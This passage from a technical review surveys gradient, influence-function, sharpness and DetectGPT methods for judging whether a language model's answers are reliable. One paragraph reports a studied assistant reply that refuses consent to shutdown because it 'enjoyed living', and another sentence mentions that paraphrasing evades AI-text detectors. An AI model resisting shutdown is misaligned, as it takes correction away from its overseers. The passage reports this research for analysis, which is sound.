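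A high correlation on these classification problems is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sampled variance tends to be largest near the boundary between classes, where $p(1-p)$ also peaks, and computing $p(1-p)$ requires no gradient. The tests also show that epistemic uncertainty in this sense differs from unfamiliarity. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that a linear classifier can't be very uncertain far from its boundary, even when the input is far from every training example. For a classifier with a single weight of 1, the derivative of the probability with respect to that weight is 0.21 at an input of 2 and 0.0005 at an input of 10.

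They then varied the size of the network on the two-class rings. The rank correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, 0.68 with 1,284, 0.66 with 17,412 and 0.87 with about a million. They attribute the dip to mid-sized networks having plausible parameter settings that scatter unevenly, while being too small for the large-network argument to apply.

For networks of up to 67 million parameters, they used a cheaper reference that takes less computation and a different classification problem. The rank correlation never fell below 0.96. But this reference treats the parameters as independent, so it shares half of the assumption under test. The ordinary correlation, which also reflects the sizes of the estimates, rose from 0.64 to 0.79 but fell to 0.70 in the largest network. It therefore did not improve steadily, as they describe, and language models are larger still. When language models answered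 questions, the epistemic estimate alone predicted which answers were correct little better than chance.

### Gradients on familiar inputs

Wang and Ji try to justify gradient methods without estimating a covariance. Their proposition that gradients vanish on familiar inputs fails when those inputs are ambiguous, as the closed form for the final layer showed. They start from the fact that, at the best-fitting parameters, the gradients over the neighbouring training examples sum to zero. To conclude that each gradient is zero, they have to assume that all these neighbours have the same label.

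Logistic regression on noisy labels shows what happens otherwise. Suppose annotators label the same input "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the model has one adjustable logit. With more data, its prediction settles at the correct probability, 0.7. The score is 0.3 for each "yes" and −0.7 for each "no", so the scores cancel on average:

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times (-0.7) = 0.$$

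However, no individual score is zero. The self-labelled gradient has a norm of 0.3 after a thousand labels and after a billion, even though the variance of the parameter goes to zero as $1/(0.21n)$ for $n$ labels. When all the labels agree, the gradient vanishes because the model's confidence approaches 1, even if every label is wrong.

In another proposition, Wang and Ji conclude that a distribution with equal variances approximates the distribution of plausible parameters, because the two both narrow to a point as the data grow and $\sigma$ shrinks. But two covariances can both shrink to zero and keep different shapes. If one parameter always has 100 times the variance of another, equal variances will misrank some questions at every sample size. Their bound for finite data also requires far more examples than the square of the number of parameters, which is a trillion for a network with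 a million parameters.

They also prove that expected gradient length, times the average size of a random parameter change, is an upper bound on how far such changes move the prediction. The bound is correct but loose. The movement is zero to first order because the average score is zero, so the leading term is quadratic. For independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each parameter, that term is $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace of the Fisher information. The trace equals the expected squared gradient norm, which is therefore a more natural measure of sensitivity to random changes than expected gradient length. The proof does not show that either quantity measures error.

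### When the input itself is the data

A model that generates images assigns a probability to the whole image. The image takes the place of the label, and if it comes from a camera, its score contains evidence from the world. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* uses such scores to detect unfamiliar images. The starting point is a classical quantity, the score statistic:

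$$s^{\top} F^{-1} s, \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log p(x),$$

where $F$ is the average outer product of the score for images that the model generates itself. Dividing by $F$ puts the gradient on the scale that the model's own samples would produce. For a thermometer model with a mean $\mu$ and a variance of 1, the statistic for a reading $v$ is $(v - \mu)^2$. Readings that the model generates average 1, and a real reading five degrees from the mean gives 25.

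An image's probability often fails to show whether the image is unfamiliar. In earlier research, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits per colour value to encode those photographs and only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers, so it gave the unfamiliar pictures higher probabilities. The probability also depends on the colour format. Converting 20 images from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and value changed the figure by 0.18 to 1.76 bits. The conversion doesn't change the score, because the conversion factor contains no model parameters.

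The full matrix was out of reach, since it would have taken about 7,700 terabytes for a model with 44 million parameters. The method therefore records the squared gradient norm of each layer, learns the usual range of each from held-out familiar images, and flags images whose combination of norms is improbable. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* compares it with a typicality test, which flags images whose probability is unusually high or low. These are some of the AUROCs for single images:

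| Type of model | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Layer gradients | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Traffic signs | House numbers | 0.986 | 0.347 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.860 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.516 | 0.368 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.557 | 0.901 |

The gradient method did better on most pairs of collections for Glow, but neither method was consistently better for the diffusion model. Even when the gradient is computed on real data, the result depends on how well the model and the approximations work.

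We could apply the same idea to a language model by computing the score of the user's question, which is also text from the world. A large value might show that the question is unlike the training text, but it wouldn't test the answer, which comes from the model.

### Fisher directions in reasoning training

The Fisher information also has directions, which can describe what training will change most easily. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the model accordingly. Such training often makes the answers longer. Their main experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on competition mathematics, with a prompt that suppresses its usual written reasoning.

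Before any reward training, the researchers sampled the model's own answers to unlabelled problems and computed the gradient of each complete answer's log-probability. From these gradients they found the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher information, which are the directions in which a small step changes the model's behaviour the most. About 0.001% of the parameters accounted for half of the first direction's squared length. Moving the weights along this direction made the model write more intermediate reasoning and delay its final answer. A single step raised accuracy on held-out problems from 44.0% to 57.8% and made the answers 4.2 times as long. Steps of the same size in random directions changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

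This doesn't mean that self-labelled gradients identified the correct answers. An eigenvector and its opposite are equally valid, so the matrix can't show which way to move the parameters. Lin and colleagues set the step size by measuring how far a reward-trained copy of the model had moved along the direction. For a small Llama model, moving the opposite way worked better. This shortened its answers, which improved their formatting and raised accuracy by 3.5 points at the best of the step sizes tried on the evaluation problems.

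The eigenvalues also helped to explain a puzzle about length. For a given problem, Qwen's longer answers were slightly less likely to be correct on average, yet reward training still lengthened them. Under an idealized training rule, the initial rate of change in average log length is

$$\sum_k \mu_k z_k r_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the eigenvalue of direction $k$, and $z_k$ and $r_k$ describe how the score along that direction varies with length and with reward. The ordinary covariance between length and reward leaves out $\mu_k$. Suppose one direction has $\mu = 10$ and $zr = 0.01$, and the rest together have $\mu = 1$ and $zr = -0.05$. The covariance is −0.04, but the predicted change in length is $0.10 - 0.05 = +0.05$.

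The formula correctly predicted whether answers would get longer or shorter in all three settings tested, including one in which a strict 32-token limit led to shorter answers. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. When the first real training step in the main setting was replayed, its net effect was to shorten answers slightly, so the agreement appeared only over several steps. The prediction also requires graded answers, since $r_k$ depends on the reward.

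They then divided the effect of 40 training steps between six leading Fisher directions and everything else. Full training raised held-out accuracy by 26.4 points. Restoring only the change along the six directions gave 15.7 points and most of the extra length. Restoring only the remaining change gave 7.5 points with much less lengthening, and restoring both recovered nearly the whole gain. When they combined the six-direction change with a remainder learned from shuffled rewards, accuracy was 4.7 to 7.2 points lower than with the six-direction change alone. The extra gain outside the leading directions therefore depended on rewards that matched the right answers.

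## Influence functions: which training data support the answer

The delta method estimates how firmly the training data as a whole determine an answer. An influence function instead estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017) used it in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* to trace a machine-learning model's predictions back to its training data without retraining the model for every example.

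### The formula

Let $z$ be a training example and $z_q$ the query, meaning the input and label whose loss we want to explain. If training gave $z$ slightly more weight, the loss on the query would change at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_q) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The gradient of the training example, on the right, gives the direction in which that example pushes the parameters. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and so has little influence. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts the push into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe this term as the "resistance" of the other training examples. In directions where the training loss is nearly flat, this resistance is low and the parameters move a long way. The query's gradient then converts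 the movement into a change in the query's loss.

A negative result means that more weight on $z$ would make the query's label more probable, so $z$ supports that label. Removing one of $n$ examples changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the estimated change in loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

Koh and Liang used a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the inverse Hessian matters. When they left the inverse Hessian out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

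### When the query is the model's own answer

The formula needs a label for the query. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the label that the model predicts, so the query's gradient is self-labelled. Each training example's score then estimates how much that example raised the model's confidence in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is true.

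Suppose a model learns about the capital of Australia from ten documents. Nine say it is Sydney and one says it is Canberra. The model chooses between the two with a single adjustable logit, and it fits the documents best by giving Sydney a probability of 0.9. The Hessian is then $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The query is the model's own answer, Sydney, and its gradient is −0.1.

| | Each "Sydney" document | The "Canberra" document |
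|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the document's loss | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Influence on the loss for "Sydney" | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| Estimated change in that loss if we remove the document | +0.011 | −0.100 |
| Actual change after refitting | +0.012 | −0.105 |

The estimates accurately show that the nine false documents support the answer and the true one opposes it. The numbers in the table would not change if Sydney really were the capital. All nine supporting documents could be copies of one mistaken web page, even though a user might take them as corroboration.

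The scores also understate the combined effect of the nine documents. Adding up their estimates suggests that removing all nine would raise the loss by 0.1 and leave Sydney with a probability of 0.81, but a model refitted to the one remaining document would give Sydney a probability of zero.

The true document has the largest score in absolute terms, so someone who read the opposing documents as well as the supporting ones would find it first. It stands out because it is outnumbered, so a lone false document among nine true ones would stand out just as much.

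A related problem arises when the model also supplies the label for a new training example. *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions* (Xu and Kazantsev, 2019) studies active-learning methods that estimate how much each candidate would improve the model. Like expected gradient length, these methods often average over the possible labels, using the model's own probabilities. In the toy case, the model assigns probability 0.9 to a new document saying Sydney and 0.1 to it saying Canberra, so the document's average influence is $0.9 \times (-0.11) + 0.1 \times 1.00 \approx 0$. The paper proves that, with cross-entropy loss, this average is the same constant for every candidate, whatever the goal, because the score averages to zero over the model's own predictions.

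### Self-influence

If the query is itself the training example, the result is called self-influence, as *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) explains. Leaving out the minus sign, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

and it estimates how much the model's fit to an example depends on having trained on that example. A high value is a sign of memorization, since the model could not have inferred the label from the rest of the data. It can also be a sign of a wrong label, because a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" conflicts with the other photographs of dogs. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find errors in datasets, and a person can check the highest-scoring examples first. The method works because the training labels come from outside the model, so a conflict between a label and the rest of the data is real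 evidence.

That evidence still needs interpreting, because a document with high self-influence may be correct. In the toy case, each "Sydney" document has a self-influence of 0.11 and the "Canberra" document has 9. If a program deleted the highest-scoring document as a probable error, it would delete the only true one, and the refitted model would assign Sydney a probability of 1.

We could also compute the self-influence of the model's answer to a new question by treating the answer as a training example. Dividing this self-influence by the number of training examples gives the delta method's estimate of the variance of the answer's log-probability. The estimate doesn't depend on the correct answer.

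### The dispute over reliability

Koh and Liang's derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for simple models but not for deep networks. For a logistic classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of removing training images and retraining.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimated influences with the results of real retraining. They began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of iris flowers. The rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

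Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that most of the mismatch comes from comparing the estimates with the wrong thing. They traced it to five sources:

1. Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution from the one that the network would reach if it continued from its trained parameters.
2. The damping that makes the Hessian invertible also keeps the parameters close to where they started.
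3. If training stopped early, retraining also teaches the network more about all the other examples.
4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. Programs solve the equation involving the Hessian only approximately.

In their experiments, the first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch, while the last two, which are errors in the calculation, were usually at least ten times smaller. They concluded that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. The estimates approximate how the parameters would respond if we minimized

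$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters, $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on $z$ and $\lambda$ is the damping. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function. With cross-entropy loss, $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's old and new predictions on training example $i$. The correct label for that example cancels out of $D_i$. The objective therefore changes the weight of one example while preserving the model's existing predictions on the others, including its mistakes.

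This reply defends the calculation, but finding out whether a model would have given an answer without a certain document still requires knowing the effect of retraining. That effect is partly random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training twice on the same data can produce different models, and argue that influence should describe a change in the whole distribution of outcomes. In this setting they also derive influence functions without assuming a single minimum, as an approximation to tracking an example's effect through a long training run. *f-INE* (2025) found that reshuffling the data changed the scores from three common methods. One example scored high when it appeared early in training and much lower when it appeared later.

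For language models, influence estimates have matched the results of retraining poorly. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed badly in most tests, partly because a change in parameters needn't produce a corresponding change in behaviour. *STRIDE* (2026) trained language models of up to 1.38 billion parameters on 256 different subsets of their training data. TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients without the Hessian, predicted the results with correlations of only 0.09 to 0.15. STRIDE's method, which learns from the effects of changing subsets of the data, did better than earlier methods.

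### Tracing a language model's answers

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the method to language models with billions of parameters. They studied four models, the largest with 52 billion. The full Hessian is too large to invert at that size, so they replaced it with an approximation to the Fisher information. For most queries they searched at least 10 million passages of training text.

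Many of the queries were replies from an AI assistant. In one, a user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

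Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages. For the eight queries whose score distributions they plotted, no single passage was estimated to multiply the reply's probability by as much as 2.7, and estimated increases of even about 11% were rare. Typical replies were therefore not recitations of a few documents. They also found that a passage had almost no influence if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query.

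The assistant that wrote the replies was a larger model with further training, so they were not strictly the studied models' own outputs. The scores indicate which texts make such a reply likely in a model before that further training, not why the assistant gave it.

Later work has used text that the model itself generated. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) had Llama 3 8B write 500 continuations of text snippets. For each continuation, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the highest-scoring training passage and measured how much more probable the continuation became. This is a reasonable test of attribution, but a passage that spread a false claim would pass as easily as one that spread a true claim. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead starts from the generated text and takes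 gradient steps in both directions, to make the text more likely and less likely.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether such rankings find the right documents. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that supported particular facts. For example, they removed sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland to test the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They kept only facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, which left 261 facts for the models trained on Wikipedia. The removed sentences should therefore rank near the top when the query is the correct statement.

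Of the ten training sentences ranked most influential, at most 26% named both the subject and the answer for Wikipedia, and at most 35% did for another collection of text. The same methods did much better on one grammatical construction, at up to 86%. In one method's Wikipedia results, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the method rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives short texts more weight.

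Some of these sentences may still have contributed to the answer. A model trained on thousands of mentions of "Paris" becomes more likely to produce the name whatever the question, so a sentence can raise an answer's probability without containing any evidence for it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) found that removing influential sentences that lacked a grammatical construction lowered accuracy on that construction more than removing the same number of random sentences did. The ranking therefore included real causes that a search for the construction would have missed.

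Sindlinger and colleagues tested only facts that the model got right, so their experiment measures how well influence functions find an answer's sources, not whether they can distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Resampled and equally good parameters

Influence functions can also estimate how much an answer would vary if the model had learned from slightly different data. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, draw $n$ examples at random from a training set of $n$, allowing repeats. If example $i$ appears $w_i$ times, the retrained parameters would be roughly

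$$\theta - \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \sum_i (w_i - 1)\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i).$$

The method draws many sets of parameters, computes the prediction for each, and takes the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. The spread is large when the model fits similar training examples badly, or when few training examples constrain the prediction. Unlike a self-labelled gradient on its own, this method uses the labels in the training data.

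For the ten documents about Australia, it gives Sydney's probability a standard deviation of 0.095. If every document names Sydney, every resample does too, and the standard deviation is zero.

Schulam and Saria tested the method on eight numerical datasets, counting a prediction as wrong if it missed the true value by more than a set amount. The method detected errors better than three alternatives on most datasets. On data from a power plant, however, no method reached an AUROC of 0.56.

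Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, look for parameter settings that fit the existing training data equally well. They find the directions in which the training loss is nearly flat and measure how much of the prediction's gradient $g$ lies along them:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \lVert U^{\top} g(x) \rVert,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the flat directions. Suppose the data determine a model's first parameter but not its second. Inputs with gradients $(5, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$ have the same gradient norm, but the first scores 0 and the second scores 4. On four small datasets, the score's correlation with the actual disagreement among 20 separately trained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

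Both methods can detect answers that the data don't determine, but they miss errors that the data consistently support. In the ten-document example, the only parameter is well determined, so there is no flat direction and the false answer gets a score of zero.

The second method can miss even unsettled answers. Madras and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities in which the label always matched an irrelevant feature. In one set, everyone labelled male wore glasses and nobody else did. The classifiers mislabelled 90% to 98% of new photographs in which the label and the feature disagreed. To detect these photographs, one version of the method computed the loss gradient for each possible label and used the lowest score. Its AUROC was 0.77 for the male label with glasses and 0.68 with hats, but only about 0.45 when the label was "attractive". The network's highest output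 probability did almost as well on the first two (0.74 and 0.68) and about as badly on the others.

It's unclear from the photographs whether the classifier should use the face or the glasses, so a measure of unsettled answers should flag the mismatches. It may miss them because a network that has learned to rely on glasses has no equally good parameter setting nearby that relies on faces. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully replace training several networks from scratch, which can reach solutions that are far apart.

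## Sharpness: how stable the answer is under small changes

Influence functions use the Hessian of the average training loss. A single question also has a Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of its own loss with respect to the parameters. If the parameters move by a small amount $\Delta$, the loss becomes approximately

$$L(y) + \nabla_\theta L(y)^{\top} \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top}\, \nabla^2_\theta L(y)\, \Delta.$$

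Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move slightly. The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and the Hessian gives its curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Researchers usually measure sharpness with either the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most, or the trace, which is proportional to the average curvature over random directions. If we add independent, zero-mean noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter, the gradient term averages to zero and the expected rise in the loss is about $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace.

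### How the label drops out

For cross-entropy loss, the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L(y) = \underbrace{J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big) J}_{\text{no label}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k (p - e_y)_k\, \nabla^2_\theta z_k}_{\text{depends on the label}}.$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) gives the same split for the average training loss.

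The first part contains no label because the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits depends only on the model's probabilities, as *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out. It equals the Fisher information. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives the general condition for this: the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's outputs must be the same for every label. Squared error also meets this condition.

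The second part is zero in the final layer, because the logits $z = Wh$ are linear in the weights and so have zero second derivatives. The final-layer Hessian is therefore the same whichever answer we use as the label. For the question about the capital of Australia, its trace is $0.46 \times 4 = 1.84$, the same as the trace of the Fisher information.

We can check this by moving Sydney's logit up by 0.1 and then down by 0.1 from its starting value. The loss for Sydney starts at 0.357, falls to 0.328 when the logit goes up, and rises to 0.388 when it goes down. The loss for Canberra starts at 1.609, rises to 1.680 when Sydney's logit goes up, and falls to 1.541 when it goes down. The slopes have opposite signs, but for both labels the average of the two new losses is 0.001 above the starting value.

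This makes final-layer sharpness easy to compute for a question with no known answer, but it also means the result can't depend on which answer is correct.

The label can affect sharpness in earlier layers. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a single logit, $\theta_1 \theta_2$, and both weights are 0.92, so that "yes" has a probability of 0.7. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 0.30 if the label is "yes" and 1.06 if it is "no". (The trace is 0.36 either way, because the logit is linear in each weight separately.) If the correct answer is "no", only the sharpness computed from the true label reflects the model's error. Averaging over labels drawn from the model's predictions removes the second part of the Hessian in every layer, since $p - e_y$ averages to zero.

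### The rescaling objection

Most research on sharpness concerns generalization, which is how well a trained model does on examples it has not seen. According to a long-standing hypothesis, models generalize better when training ends in a wide, flat region of the loss than in a narrow valley. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most measures of flatness depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

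Their argument uses rectifiers, a common component that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we multiply all the weights before a rectifier by 10 and divide all the weights after it by 10, every output stays the same. The derivatives do not. In the yes-or-no example, the weights could change from 0.92 and 0.92 to 9.2 and 0.092:

| | Weights 0.92 and 0.92 | Weights 9.2 and 0.092 |
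|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Self-labelled gradient norm | 0.39 | 2.76 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 0.36 | 17.8 |
| Gradient norm, each entry multiplied by its weight | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Trace, each entry multiplied by its squared weight | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Dinh and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, the same trick can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is nonzero. So for any such model there is another that gives identical answers and looks far sharper.

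Rescaling can also change how a detector ranks questions within one model. Suppose the first-layer and second-layer gradient norms are 3 and 1 for question A, and 1 and 2 for question B. The total norms are 3.16 and 2.24, so A looks more doubtful. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's halves the first-layer norms and doubles the second-layer ones. The totals become 2.5 for A and 4.03 for B, which reverses the order. An AUROC computed from these norms could therefore change even though the model answers every question as before. The equal-variance estimate of Grünefeld and colleagues has the same weakness because it is a squared gradient norm.

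A raw norm therefore partly measures how training happened to distribute scale between layers. It may still work in practice, because developers don't rescale layers at random and weight decay favours balanced weights (the sum of squares is 1.7 for the first pair of weights in the table and 85 for the second).

### Scale-invariant measures

One remedy is to move each weight in proportion to its own size. *ASAM* (2021) calls the result adaptive sharpness. The last two rows of the table show why this works, since when a weight grows tenfold, its derivative shrinks tenfold. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) proposes another measure that solves the problem and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) instead combines sharpness with the size of the parameters, because a rescaling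 that lowers one often raises the other.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) confirmed that the rescaling objection doesn't apply to adaptive sharpness, but found that the measure often failed to predict how well modern networks generalize. For 56 image classifiers with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, which also included a language model, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to generalization. In several cases, sharper models made fewer errors on out-of-distribution inputs.

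Adaptive sharpness also depends on the classifier's confidence. Once a classifier fits all its training examples, multiplying its logits by a large constant pushes both the loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any top answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues removed this effect by repeating their measurements with logits rescaled to a standard size, but the correlations did not improve overall.

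da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, offer an explanation for these poor results. The attention layers in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, multiply two weight matrices together. We can multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse without changing the output, which allows many more changes than rescaling single weights. Their measure, geodesic sharpness, treats all such equivalent settings as a single point. They report a stronger correlation with generalization than any they knew of, for both image and language transformers.

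Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, also treats equivalent parameter settings as one, and studies models that fit their training data perfectly under squared error. For these models, the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared norm of the gradients of the model's outputs, because the rest of the Hessian is weighted by the error, which is zero. Under further assumptions about the data, a small trace guarantees good generalization. The numerical check used a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, and it tested a bound on flatness, not the generalization guarantee.

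So it is still unclear how well sharpness predicts generalization, even with the scale problem fixed. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly on artificial tasks. Even if sharpness did predict generalization well, we could use it to choose between models but not to identify which of a model's answers are wrong.

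### Curvature and memorisation

Curvature can also describe single examples, and the clearest results concern memorisation, in which a model stores a particular training example instead of a pattern that covers it. Some of this research measures curvature with respect to the input instead of the parameters, which is how the loss bends when the pixels change slightly and the network stays fixed. Input curvature has its own scale problem, which Dinh and colleagues also pointed out. Storing pixel values as numbers from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 makes the second derivatives 65,025 times larger.

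In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured input curvature for every training image. They nudged the pixels in random directions, recorded how much the gradient of the loss on the dataset's label changed, and averaged the squared change over all of training. They compared the results with memorisation scores that other researchers had computed by training thousands of networks with and without particular images. The cosine similarity between the two lists was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet. These figures overstate the agreement, because two lists of mostly positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even when they are only loosely related.

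In a second test, which gives better evidence, the researchers changed between 1% and 10% of the labels at random, trained a network until it had memorised them, and checked whether the images with changed labels had the highest curvature. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of labels changed, curvature had an AUROC of 97.4%, compared with 92.4% for Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors. With 10% changed, curvature scored 92.9% and Confident Learning 93.4%. Curvature also found real errors. In networks trained without weight decay, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. As with self-influence, this works only because the labels come from outside the model.

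The link is also weaker for single examples than for groups. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) reports a strong linear relationship on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but each point on its plots is the highest curvature among images with similar memorisation scores. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that average input curvature indicates how much an image-generating model has memorised, but that an individual image's curvature poorly predicts how often the model will copy it.

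### Memorised text in flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured curvature in the parameters using labels drawn from the model's own predictions, which approximates the Fisher information. They also averaged over many texts, which reverses the usual association between memorisation and sharpness. A memorised passage may be very sharp in one direction, but other passages are sharp in different directions. A direction with a curvature of 50 for one text in 1,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.05, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Memorised material should therefore lie mostly in directions with low average curvature.

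To test this, they removed the flattest components from some of the weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They used training passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. The edit cut exact recitation of these passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. It cut recitation of famous historical quotations to 16.1%, while another method that trains on examples of memorised text left it at 60.0%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

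Curvature was not essential to this result. A simpler edit, which removes the smallest components of the weight matrices without using gradients or data, reduced recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations. In a smaller model, the curvature-based edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations, with 27.7% recitation against 39.6% for the simpler edit.

The edit had very different effects on other abilities:

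| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. The unedited model therefore relied on the flat directions for many correct answers, and treating that reliance as a sign of error would mean rejecting true but obscure facts.

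The same edit made an image classifier more accurate. Merullo and colleagues had trained it with random labels on 10% of its images. On those images, the edit reduced how often the classifier gave the false label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised how often it gave the true one from 10.5% to 66.5%. Random labels are an especially favourable case, though, because the classifier has to memorise each false label separately. A misconception that appears in thousands of documents could be part of the shared structure that the edit preserves.

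### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, applied curvature to a different problem, telling whether a given language model wrote a passage. Their curvature concerns the space of nearby texts. The parameters stay fixed, and a second model makes about 100 slightly different versions of the passage by replacing short spans of words. The method then computes

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(\tilde{x}),$$

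where $x$ is the passage and each $\tilde{x}$ is a rewritten version. If most small changes make the text less probable, the passage sits near a local peak of the model's log-probability and $d$ is large. Mitchell and colleagues show that, for small symmetric changes, $d$ is approximately half the trace of the Hessian with its sign reversed.

Text written by a model tends to lie near such peaks, unlike human writing. On news articles, the method separated the output of the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX from human writing with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training examples. For two 175-billion-parameter models, its average was 0.83, about the same as the 0.82 of a detector trained on millions of examples. The method performed worse when one model scored another's text, and Mitchell and colleagues cite other research showing that paraphrasing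 can evade such detectors.

The experiments compared machine text with human text, regardless of whether either was true. The Australian question shows that a false answer can have a higher $d$ than the true one. We can treat the three possible answers as rewrites of one another. Sydney has a log-probability of −0.36 and the other two average −1.96, so $d = 1.60$. For Canberra, $d$ is −0.28, because replacing it with Sydney makes the text more probable. Sydney, the false answer, is at the peak, and a person who correctly wrote Canberra would have produced text that looks less like the model's.

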